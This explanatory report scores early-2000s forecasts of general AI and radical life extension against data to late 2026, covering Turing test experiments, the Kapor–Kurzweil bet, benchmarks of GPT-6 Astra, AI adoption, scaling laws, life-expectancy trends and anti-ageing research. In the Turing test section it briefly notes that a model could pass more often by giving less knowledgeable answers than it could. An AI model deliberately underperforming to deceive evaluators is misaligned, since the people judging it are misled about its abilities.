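Someone could test the two rules by marking the 2019 list again in 2029. The result would describe only his typical prediction, and general AI may not be typical. Many of the failures on the list were about gadgets and habits, which depend on what people choose to buy.

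### Software, hardware and biology

A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, who had marked some of the predictions himself, thought Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. In 1999 Kurzweil expected neural networks to be in wide use by 2019, an idea many researchers would then have dismissed. He also expected glasses that caption speech as people talk, and translation programs good enough for ordinary conversation. These became practical only shortly before the deadline. He expected computers to use carbon nanotube chips, but the industry still used silicon.

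Some of the clearest failures were in biology. Kurzweil's 2001 essay included an early version of his forecast that medicine would outpace ageing. It allowed ten years and had failed by 2011. He based it partly on a claim that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, when the American figure was about 0.2 years. IEEE Spectrum noted his enthusiasm for drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply. In the main text of the 1999 book, he said only that they would help to reduce cancer. The book also has an imagined conversation in which a woman from the future tells him that such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and he replies that he had not been willing to predict that.

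The examples fit the commenter's impression, but none of the audits counted software, hardware and biology separately. A reader who looked for patterns in the 2019 marks found that the largest statistical factor explained only 14% of the variation, so the successes and failures did not fall into a few neat groups. Many predictions about software also failed. For example, Kurzweil expected that in 2009 people would dictate most text and rely on software for most teaching.

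Kurzweil tended to be more accurate about what a program would be able to do than about what most people would do with it. Speech recognition, for example, did become very good, but people went on typing, just as they went on meeting in person when they could have used video. If that pattern holds, his date for a machine that passes the Turing test deserves more trust than his dates for the social changes he expected to follow. The pattern gives no reason to trust his medical forecasts, which depend on treatments that nobody has yet made to work.

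## How far AI and automation had come by late 2026

By late 2026 a computer had passed a short version of the Turing test, and AI systems could do some work that would take a skilled person more than a day. Most firms still did not use AI, and researchers disagreed about whether any system counted as general AI.

### Conversation

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge exchange text messages for five minutes with two hidden partners at once, a person and a program, and then say which was the person. According to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, the participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Jones and Bergen randomly assigned them to be judges or hidden partners.

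The programs included the language models GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, from Meta. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, served as a baseline. In some conversations the researchers told the model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. In others they also gave it a character to play, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. They later ran a longer version of the test with 205 new participants and a newer model, GPT-5.

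| Conversation | Program | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, with a character to play | GPT-4.5 | 73% |
| | LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% |
| 5 minutes, without one | GPT-4.5 | 36% |
| | LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% |
| | GPT-4o | 21% |
| | ELIZA | 23% |
| 15 minutes, with a character to play | GPT-5 | 59% |
| | LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% |
| 15 minutes | ELIZA | 17% |

A judge who cannot tell the program from the person will pick the program as the human half the time, so a perfect imitation would score 50%. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, which means the judges noticed differences between the two but misread them. If those differences stayed the same, a judge who had learned this could reverse every guess and be right 73% of the time. Experienced judges might do much better than these students and volunteers did.

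Turing's criterion was a comparison too. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that he asked whether judges would be wrong as often with a machine as with a man pretending to be a woman. His figures about five-minute conversations were a separate prediction for around 2000, which was off by about 25 years.

Other experiments gave less clear results. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025), by Jones, Rathi and colleagues, each judge talked to a single partner for five minutes. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, but they called real people human more often. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants read online group discussions and tried to distinguish real ones from those written by a language model. They correctly identified the human discussions 61% of the time, and longer discussions were not significantly easier to identify. However, participants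 could not ask questions, which would have given them more chances to detect a machine.

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) tested 37 AI systems on six tasks, including conversation, word association and estimating colours, using 1,916 human judges. They titled their paper *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, which implies that a gap between people and machines remained.

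In 2005 Kurzweil treated passing the Turing test as a sign of human-level intelligence. That was a mistake, judging by how the models passed. Judges tended to take a partner for human if it made small typing errors or did not know something, so a model could improve its chances by giving less knowledgeable answers than it could. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell made a similar point in *Science*. eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges* quotes her as saying that fluent language, like skill at chess, is not conclusive proof of general intelligence.

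### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor uses a much harder test. In 2002 Kapor bet that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The stake, $20,000 according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. A committee of three picks three judges and three people to compete with the computer. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat on the committee and agree on the third member. Every judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours per trial.

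To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must also equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. If the judges rank it 2, 3 and 4, for example, its median is 3, so at least two of the people must have medians of 3 or lower.

| | Jones and Bergen | Kapor–Kurzweil bet |
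|---|---|---|
| Length of conversation | 5 or 15 minutes, shared between two partners | 2 hours with each candidate |
| People competing with the computer | 1 | 3 |
| What each judge decides | Which of two is human | Whether each of four is human, and their order |
| Who the judges are | Students and paid volunteers | Three people chosen by the committee |

Even the first requirement is harder than it looks. If each judge independently takes the computer for a person with probability p, the chance that at least two of the three do so is

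3p²(1 − p) + p³

GPT-4's 54% comes from judges who gave a verdict on one partner at a time, as the bet requires. At that rate, a computer would have about a 56% chance of fooling at least two of three judges, and about an 18% chance of doing so in three trials in a row. A session has at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee would have to decide. These figures also assume that two hours of questions would expose the computer no more often than five minutes did, which is doubtful.

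The ranking test is demanding for a different reason. Even a perfect imitation of a person could fail it. If a fourth real person took the computer's place, they would have better than even odds of passing a single trial, but could easily rank below two of the others by chance.

Kurzweil can win the bet as soon as a computer passes the Turing test, but Kapor can't win until the end of 2029. Nobody had publicly announced a winner by late 2026, so the bet was still open. Barnett (2020) asked on Metaculus, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, whether a computer will pass under the bet's rules, and forecasters there have put the chance at 85%. Kurzweil expected many doubtful claims of success before a real one, and in 2014 he rejected the claim that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed.

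### Longer and harder tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, which is hard to judge from a few minutes of conversation. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. This was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026. The horizon therefore grew at least 270-fold in three years, doubling about every four and a half months.

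METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon is also the task length at which half of attempts fail, a failure rate an employer would rarely accept from a person.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored very well on some tests and much worse on others. Its mathematics score comes from ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化*, its puzzle scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest from Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

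| Test | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems with answers that can be checked | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, with saved reasoning | Work out the rules and aim of unfamiliar games | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | The same games | 62.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automate a workflow that has several steps | 41.4% |

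Astra did best on problems with definite answers and worst at setting up a whole workflow. The tests differ in difficulty, so a score of 41.4% does not mean 41.4% of human ability. Few people could solve the mathematics problems, and many would struggle to automate an office process.

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depended heavily on the set-up. In the standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, while the other also let it keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next. R&D World put the best score among earlier models at 0.50%, so even the lower score, 62.7%, was a huge advance. But people have solved every game, and according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, rival developers could not use the set-up that produced the higher score.

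AI research is a harder test because it includes deciding what a result means. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave two research questions from unpublished papers to agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, but they suggest that writing the code for an experiment had become easier to automate than judging the experiment.

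### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might one day look back on this time, and perhaps this model, as the point when AGI was created. According to Business Standard, OpenAI did not formally make that claim in its launch materials. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, went further and said AGI had arrived, but gave no definition or further evidence.

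OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra's scores on office tasks do not establish that it meets this definition. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work in dozens of occupations. A GDPval result would have been more relevant evidence than results on puzzles.

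ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 games, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. But ARC Prize said that mastering the games does not prove AGI, because each game is a closed world with fixed rules. A new employee, by contrast, has to deal with vague instructions, colleagues who disagree, and aims that change halfway through the job.

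The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepted that Astra was a real advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, posted on launch day, Marcus (2026) called the robustness of its new abilities the key question and expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He also complained that OpenAI had given early access to enthusiasts but not sceptics, and had revealed little about how the system works. These are good reasons to withhold judgement, but they are not evidence that Astra fails at such tasks.

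Some researchers think that general AI arrived before Astra. ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만* describes an article in *Nature* from early 2026 that defines general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth across many fields. The definition doesn't require a system to be perfect, superhuman or humanlike, or to be able to do everything, since no person can. The *Nature* article concluded that language models already qualified. ZDNet Korea contrasts this with a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that making current systems bigger would lead to human-level AI. The two groups may disagree less than it seems, because the surveyed researchers could have had a stricter definition in mind.

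The forecasters of 2007 wrote down what they expected, so we can judge AI by their standards. This avoids a complaint that defenders of AI often make, that critics keep raising the standard. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) relays an argument from *Scientific American* that someone from 1995 might call today's systems superhuman, which may be true of a first impression.

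Legg's criteria are the easiest to apply because he proposed a procedure in which testers give a system a large set of typical human tasks, then spend months searching for failures. No one has published such a test of Astra, and the benchmarks cannot replace the set of tasks because most of them test specialists' work. Astra would probably fail such a test. It scored 62.7% in the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up on games that ordinary people have solved, and a search team would need to find only a few such failures.

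Legg's standard for full AGI is higher still, because it includes achievements such as new scientific theories. The recent results in mathematics are the best evidence that AI is approaching that level in one field. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how it was found, whereas a theory in biology or economics may take years of experiments to test.

### Firms, jobs and output

AI adoption was growing steadily from a low level. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to US Census Bureau survey data cited in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At that pace, half of firms would be using AI in about 2031. Their use could range from drafting an occasional email to replacing a department.

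Large companies were further ahead. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were extending their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies may need time to reorganise their work before profits rise, but they may also be spending money on tools that don't help much.

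The clearest sign that AI has affected jobs is among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The title of their study begins *No Widespread Displacement*, which is a fair summary of the wider labour market. Other changes, such as the end of a hiring boom in software, could explain part of the gap.

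Studies of output help to explain why AI has had large effects on individual tasks but not yet on the economy. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it.

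Yudkowsky had predicted in 2000 that automation would start with programming, and he was right. The broader forecast was that general AI would do nearly all human work, and nothing like that had happened by late 2026. Barney Pell's more modest marker, a machine that could do the work employers give to high-school students, had been only partly met. AI could answer customers' questions and enter data, but it could not stock shelves or wait on tables without a capable robot.

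The forecast of mass automation could still come true. Most people who made it expected general AI to come first, and on the strict definitions that has not happened. The figures are better evidence of how fast the change is happening than of whether the forecast is right. Firms take years to adopt a capable system even after it goes on sale, so a forecaster who gives one date for both general AI and mass automation is probably too early about the automation.

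### How engineers built these systems

The systems that made this progress are neural networks, most of them based on the transformer, a design that eight researchers at Google published in 2017. Training usually begins with the network reading part of a text and giving a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If it gives the right word a probability p, its error is −ln p, so a probability of 10% gives an error of 2.3, and 20% gives 1.6. After each batch of text, backpropagation makes the error slightly smaller.

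Predicting text is a simple task, but doing it very well requires a lot of knowledge. For example, understanding a proof helps in predicting its last line. Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. They also give it problems whose solutions can be checked, such as writing programs that must pass a test, and strengthen whatever led to a correct solution. Finally, they connect it to tools such as a web browser and a place to keep notes.

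OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020. Kurzweil estimated that a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and at that rate it would take one year to do that many. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take a brain more than 60 years. Companies did this computation in a few months by using thousands of chips at once. These brain times depend on Kurzweil's estimate, which could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

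In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found a regular relationship between computation and error. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, they reported that if C is the amount of computation, used as efficiently as possible, then

error is proportional to C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation therefore lowers the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much. If a developer's budget stayed fixed and the price of computation halved every two and a half years, that increase would take 50 years. The computation used in leading models has instead grown four- to fivefold a year, mostly because developers have spent more, and at that rate the same increase takes about nine years.

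### Which reasoning of 2007 held up

Kurzweil was right that more computing power would lead to much more capable AI. Pinker and others who dismissed that argument underestimated how far engineers could get by enlarging networks. But in 2005 Kurzweil had no equivalent of Kaplan's formula, so he could not say how much a given amount of computing would improve software. Even Kaplan's formula gives only the error in predicting words, so no one could have used it to work out when a model would be able to run an office.

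The growth also came more from spending than from the falling prices he emphasised, and companies did not develop the software by reverse-engineering the brain. AI Impacts records that he had relied on the amount of brain-scan data doubling every year. The data that mattered turned out to be text, pictures and computer code, which is closer to his brief suggestion in 2001 that networks could learn by reading the world's books.

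Goertzel's case is more mixed. He wanted engineers to design separate parts for logic, memory and learning, and to make them work together. In current systems, one large network learns most of those abilities from data. Still, the difference between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores supports his view that memory matters a great deal. ARC Prize also found that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact symbolic shorthand of its own. Marcus, who had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbols, took this as vindication. It also gives Goertzel some support, but his design called for people to build the logic system by hand, whereas Astra apparently learned to use symbols in training.

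He was right that the field lacked money. In 2026 four American technology companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending, much of it on data centres for AI, according to Tom's Hardware. The experts polled in 2009 had doubted that money would help much without new ideas. Progress has been much faster than most of them expected, but they had a point about the need for new ideas. The transformer was a new idea from a small team, and it cost very little compared with what companies later spent on using it. A crash programme in 2006 would have had to find something like it first.

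### Scoring the forecasts

How several forecasts score depends on what counts as general AI. The table's loose definition, from the *Nature* article, is broad competence across many fields, with gaps allowed. By that standard, general AI had arrived by early 2026. The strict definition requires a system to match skilled people at every kind of intellectual work without supervision, which no system had been shown to do. "Lapsed" means the date passed before the event happened.

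| Forecast | Loose definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: target of 2010 | Lapsed | Lapsed |
| Yudkowsky: smarter-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2020 | Lapsed | Lapsed |
| Voss: almost certainly before late 2017 | Lapsed | Lapsed |
| Goertzel: 2016, if we really tried | Lapsed, condition not met | Lapsed, condition not met |
| Goertzel: 2020, with concerted funding | Lapsed, condition not met | Lapsed, condition not met |
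| Goertzel, in 2018: before August 2028 | Met | Open |
| Kurzweil: 2029 | Met early | Open |
| Legg: 90% for 2018 to 2036 | Met | Open |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open | Open |

Vinge's forecast is still open in both columns because it requires a mind that surpasses people in every kind of thinking. Voss's forecast fails in both because the language models of 2017 could barely write a coherent paragraph.

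Under the loose definition, Legg's forecast is the most accurate, since 2025 was his most likely year, and Kurzweil's would be a few years too late. But both men now use stricter standards, and by those their forecasts are still open. Kurzweil requires an AI that can do everything any person can do, and Legg's minimal AGI has to hold up when people spend months looking for failures.

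## What happened to lifespans and ageing research after 2007

Between 2007 and 2024, remaining life expectancy for Americans aged 65 grew by about 0.6 months per calendar year, compared with the roughly twelve months per year required for longevity escape velocity. Drugs have lengthened the lives of laboratory mice by about a third at best, and nobody has yet shown that a treatment slows ageing in people or extends their lives by repairing age-related damage.

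### Gains at birth and at 65

Statisticians normally calculate life expectancy from a period life table, which shows how long 100,000 newborns would live on average if the death rates at every age in one year never changed. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, call this a "snapshot". Babies born that year will face the death rates of later years, which may be lower.

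US life expectancy at birth was 78.1 years in 2007, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and people aged 65 could expect to live another 18.8 years. In 2024, the figures were 79.0 at birth and 19.7 at age 65, according to *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026). Swiss life expectancy at birth was about 82 in 2007, and Salon's *Rising US life expectancy isn't what it seems* (2026) gives 84.3 today.

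| | 2007 | Latest | Months gained per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, at birth | 78.1 | 79.0 (2024) | 0.6 |
| United States, at 65 | 18.8 | 19.7 (2024) | 0.6 |
| Japanese women, at birth | 86.0 | 87.1 (2024) | 0.8 |
| Japanese women, at 65 | 23.6 | 24.4 (2024) | 0.6 |
| Japanese men, at birth | 79.2 | 81.1 (2024) | 1.3 |
| Japanese men, at 65 | 18.6 | 19.5 (2024) | 0.6 |
| Switzerland, at birth | About 82 | 84.3 | About 1.5 |

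Life expectancy at 65 rose at the same pace in Japan as in the United States, so America's particular health problems are not the main reason the pace was slow. The pandemic isn't either, because the American figure had reached only 19.6 years by 2019, a gain of 0.8 months a year from 2007. The CDC first published 18.6 years for 2007 and later revised it. Using the original figure would raise the gain from 2007 to 2024 to about 0.8 months a year.

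Kurzweil's claim that people now get back four months for every year they live is about six times too high for Americans of 65. It is close to the worldwide gain in life expectancy, which includes better survival among children. Hum, Verguet and colleagues (2015), in *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy*, estimated that this gain slowed from 5.9 to 4.0 months a year between 1950 and 2010. If the gain for Americans of 65 was really 0.64 months in 2025, it would have to grow by about 52% a year to reach twelve months in 2032, instead of the 17% a year that Kurzweil's figures imply.

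Gains at birth and at 65 measure different things. Life expectancy at birth equals the average number of years lived before 65, plus the share of people who reach 65 multiplied by the years they have left. For the United States:

| | 2007 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average years lived before 65 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Share who reach 65 | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| Years left at 65 | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 78.1 | 79.0 |

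About nine-tenths of the American gain in life expectancy at birth therefore came from people living longer after 65. Death rates among younger people barely improved. At 2024 death rates, slightly fewer newborns would reach 40 than at 2007 rates.

Life expectancy at birth and at 65 can change by very different amounts in a single year. Between 2023 and 2024, American life expectancy rose by about seven months at birth but only about two months at 65. Arias and colleagues attribute 45% of the improvement at birth to fewer deaths from unintentional injuries, which include drug overdoses, 11% to COVID-19 and 6% to homicide. The gain at birth is therefore a poor measure of progress against ageing, even though seven months in a year is more than half the rate needed for escape velocity.

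That could easily happen again with the figures for 2025. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026) reported in *Mortality in the United States* that the age-adjusted death rate fell by another 4.6%. Life expectancy probably reached a record (McPhillips, 2026, *US life expectancy on track to reach record high*), but falling overdose deaths again seem to have played a large part.

Progress of that kind is also limited. If no American died before 65 and death rates after 65 stayed as they were in 2024, life expectancy at birth would be 84.7 years (65 plus the 19.7 years expected at that age), barely above Switzerland's. According to *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011*, gains after 65 were slow and probably slowing further.

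### How far death rates would have to fall

Death rates are a more direct measure of how far away escape velocity is. In 2024, 1,773 of every 100,000 Americans aged 65 to 74 died, and 4,264 of every 100,000 aged 75 to 84. The rate is 2.4 times as high in the older group, so it rises by about 9% with each year of age. For a person's risk of dying to stay level as they get older, the death rate at each age would have to fall by about 8% every year. Even in 2024, when the country was recovering from the pandemic, it fell by only about 2% in both age groups.

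The twelve-month threshold applies to the whole group, including the people who die during the year. A person who survives from 65 to 66 loses less than a full year of life expectancy even without medical progress, because the average at 65 includes people who die before 66. On the 2007 table, her remaining years fall from 18.8 to 18.1, so she needs a gain of about nine months a year to keep them constant. A gain of 0.6 months a year is far below both thresholds.

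### Two studies that predict slower gains

In 2024 the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues published a study in *Nature Aging* on whether radical life extension was already under way. They used death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and eight of the longest-lived countries. In the long-lived populations, life expectancy at birth had risen by an average of 6.5 years, or about 2.7 months a year, and the gains had slowed. They concluded that no more than 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100. At the American death rates of 2024, 3.0% of women and 1.2% of men would do so.

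Olshansky's team defined radical life extension as a rise in life expectancy at birth of 0.3 years per calendar year. The long-lived countries fell short of even this threshold, which is much lower than what de Grey or Kurzweil meant. But the study calls radical life extension implausible this century unless scientists can markedly slow biological ageing, so it does not rule out de Grey's plan, which is to intervene in ageing.

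Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, followed people born in the same year instead of using death rates from a single calendar year. They studied people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Most of these people are still alive, so the researchers had to forecast the missing death rates, using six methods.

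For people born between 1900 and 1938, the highest national life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Forecasts from all six methods showed a slower rise, between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year, with no group born by 2000 reaching an average of 100.

The methods may be too pessimistic. To check, Andrade and colleagues used five of them to forecast the already known lifespans of people born between 1919 and 1938. One method's forecasts were too low by 2.4 years on average, which is 79% of the gap between its later forecasts and the old trend. Another method was off by only 0.4 years, or 13% of its gap. Pessimism could therefore explain much of the slowdown forecast with the first method but very little of the slowdown forecast with the second.

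The ages at which gains slowed matter more for the forecasts of 2007. In Switzerland, better survival under the age of five had been adding 0.24 years to life expectancy with each successive birth year, but this fell to 0.07. This drop was observed, since everyone in the study was already past childhood. The contribution from survival over the age of 60 hardly changed, from 0.11 to a forecast 0.09 years. When Andrade and colleagues assumed that death rates would fall twice as fast as forecast, the total gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years, still below the old pace.

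Life expectancy rose more slowly mostly because child deaths had become rare, so the slowdown is little evidence of whether doctors can treat ageing. It is still a strong reason not to extend the twentieth-century rise into the future. Gains in life expectancy past 60, which are relevant to ageing, were neither collapsing nor speeding up.

Believers in life extension reply that past trends cannot rule out new treatments. De Grey (2004) argued in *Escape Velocity* that modest success tends to encourage scientists and lead to advances far beyond what they expected. Blagosklonny (2021) argued in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that drugs against ageing lengthen animals' lives but doctors have not yet used them on people, so human records can't show a fixed limit. Andrade and colleagues accept that a medical breakthrough could upset their forecasts and say their results are not evidence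 for or against a biological limit.

The reply is sound, but it is a better defence of de Grey than of Kurzweil. De Grey expected little change until the first treatments worked, then a jump, so flat figures before then fit his forecast. Kurzweil forecast that life expectancy would soon be rising by a year every year, and seventeen years of data show no move toward this. Even if the reply is accepted, de Grey's forecast still needs laboratory evidence to support it.

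### The oldest person

The record age at death has not changed since 1997, when Jeanne Calment died in France at 122. A. M. Shorrocks and coauthors still described her as the oldest verified person in *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025). Kane Tanaka, who died in Japan in 2022 at 119, has come closest since 2007. The oldest living person, Ethel Caterham of England, turned 116 in August 2025, so nobody can break the record before 2032.

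Calment's record is a poor early test of de Grey's forecast, though, because 60-year-olds rejuvenated tomorrow would need more than 60 years to beat it.

### Mice

Rapamycin, which doctors use to stop patients rejecting transplanted organs, is the best replicated drug for lengthening the lives of normal mice. The US National Institute on Aging tests such drugs in three laboratories at once, using genetically varied mice, which makes a chance result less likely. In 2009 its researchers reported on mice given rapamycin from 20 months of age, roughly equivalent to 60 in a person. The age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. A higher dose from nine months of age raised median lifespan by 26% in females and 23% in males.

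Combining drugs can extend lifespan further. In 2025 a team at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported that rapamycin and trametinib, a cancer drug, together raised median lifespan by about 35% in female mice and 27% in males. These mice also started treatment long before old age.

De Grey's milestone was much harder to reach. It required tripling the one year that two-year-old mice have left, so that they would live to about five. One mouse has come within a week of that age, but it was a dwarf born without a working receptor for growth hormone, and it died in 2003, before most of these forecasts. The researchers who discovered rapamycin's effect on mouse lifespan estimated that starting the drug at 20 months increased remaining life by 28% to 38%, whereas tripling it would require an increase of 200%.

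*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* lists two newer approaches that have lengthened animals' lives: removing senescent cells and reprogramming cells. In reprogramming, scientists switch on a few genes that turn an adult cell partway back towards an embryonic state. In 2024 the company Rejuvenate Bio reported that this had more than doubled the remaining life of very old mice. Measuring the gain against remaining life can make a small effect sound large. The untreated mice lived about nine more weeks and the treated ones about eighteen and a half, which lengthened their whole lives by about 7%.

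De Grey tested his central idea, that repairs work better together, at the LEV Foundation, which he set up in 2022 after leaving the SENS Research Foundation. Its first large study used about 1,000 mice, aged 18 months at the start, and four treatments:

- rapamycin
- a drug to kill senescent cells
- a gene therapy to lengthen telomeres
- a transplant of blood stem cells from young mice

Each mouse got none, one, three or all four of the treatments. The researchers left out one treatment at a time to see which ones mattered in combination. They aimed to add twelve months to the average lifespan. Some treated groups outlived the untreated mice, but none gained close to twelve months.

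The study was a fair test of those four treatments at those doses, but not of SENS as a whole, because it left out several of the seven repairs, including those for mitochondrial genes and the bonds that stiffen tissue. Still, de Grey had expected success in mice within about ten years of adequate funding. Nearly twenty years later, in late 2026, no one had reached that milestone, and the best results in late-treated mice were gains of months.

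### Trials in people

Trials of drugs that kill senescent cells have mostly disappointed. Unity Biotechnology tested injections of one in 183 patients with arthritic knees, and reported in 2020 that it relieved pain no better than a placebo. Its second drug, for an eye disease caused by diabetes, missed the main goal of a trial in 2025, and the company began to shut down that year.

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic tested a different pair of drugs, dasatinib and quercetin, in a 20-week trial of bone health in 60 postmenopausal women. In results published in 2024, the drugs did not reduce bone breakdown, although a marker of bone formation rose temporarily. Women who began with more senescent cells seemed to benefit more, which is a reason for another trial but not yet evidence that the treatment works.

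Senescent cells may still be harmful despite these failures. A drug may kill too few of them, or the wrong ones, and a badly worn joint may not recover when they are gone. But these trials tested treatments for particular diseases over weeks or months, a much easier task than making a 60-year-old biologically 40.

Reprogramming is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 US regulators allowed Life Biosciences, a Boston company, to begin the first human trial of partial reprogramming, in people with optic nerve damage. The eye is a sensible starting point because doctors can treat it separately from the rest of the body. The trial mainly tests safety, since a cell that goes too far back towards an embryonic state can form a tumour. In *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, Shorrocks, who studies cancer cells, and coauthors doubt, partly because of such side effects, that any of the prominent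 proposals will let people live as long as they like.

Testing directly whether a drug slows ageing would take much longer. In the 2010s American researchers designed a trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, that would follow 3,000 older people for six years to see whether the drug delayed several diseases at once. A decade later they still hadn't raised enough money to run it.

### Cheap sequencing, expensive drugs

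The cost of reading a human genome did fall almost as fast as Kurzweil had claimed, halving about every 13 months between 2007 and 2022. Medicine did not advance at the same pace, or new drugs would now be very cheap and plentiful.

In studies published in 2003 and 2016, a team at Tufts University estimated what companies spend on each approved drug, including the cost of failures and of tying up money for years. Other researchers have reached lower figures, but the team used similar methods both times, so its two estimates can be compared.

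| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of sequencing a human genome | $9 million (2007) | $500 (2022) | 18,000 times cheaper |
| New drugs approved by the main US drug centre | 18 (2007) | 50 (2024) | 2.8 times as many |
| Cost per approved drug, in 2013 dollars | $1.0 billion (2003 study) | $2.6 billion (2016 study) | About 2.5 times as expensive |
| Average time from first human trial to approval | 90 months (2003 study) | 97 months (2016 study) | Slightly longer |

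Measuring from 2007 makes the growth in drug approvals look especially large, since 2007 was an unusually poor year. The number of new drugs per dollar stopped falling in about 2010 after a long decline, but it has not come close to doubling each year since.

The reason is that testing drugs on people has always taken longer than sequencing. Suppose a project spends one year finding a drug and eight testing it on people. If computers cut the first year to a day, the project still takes eight years. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. A treatment that entered its first human trial in 2026 and took the average time would reach patients in about 2034, two years after Kurzweil's latest date.

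AI has so far sped up mainly the early steps of drug development. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins, which once took laboratories months or years to work out. DeepMind has released predictions for about 200 million proteins. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target in the body and design a drug for it, rentosertib, which treats scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients reported in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out slightly more air after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out slightly less. The trial was small and short, so larger ones have to confirm the result.

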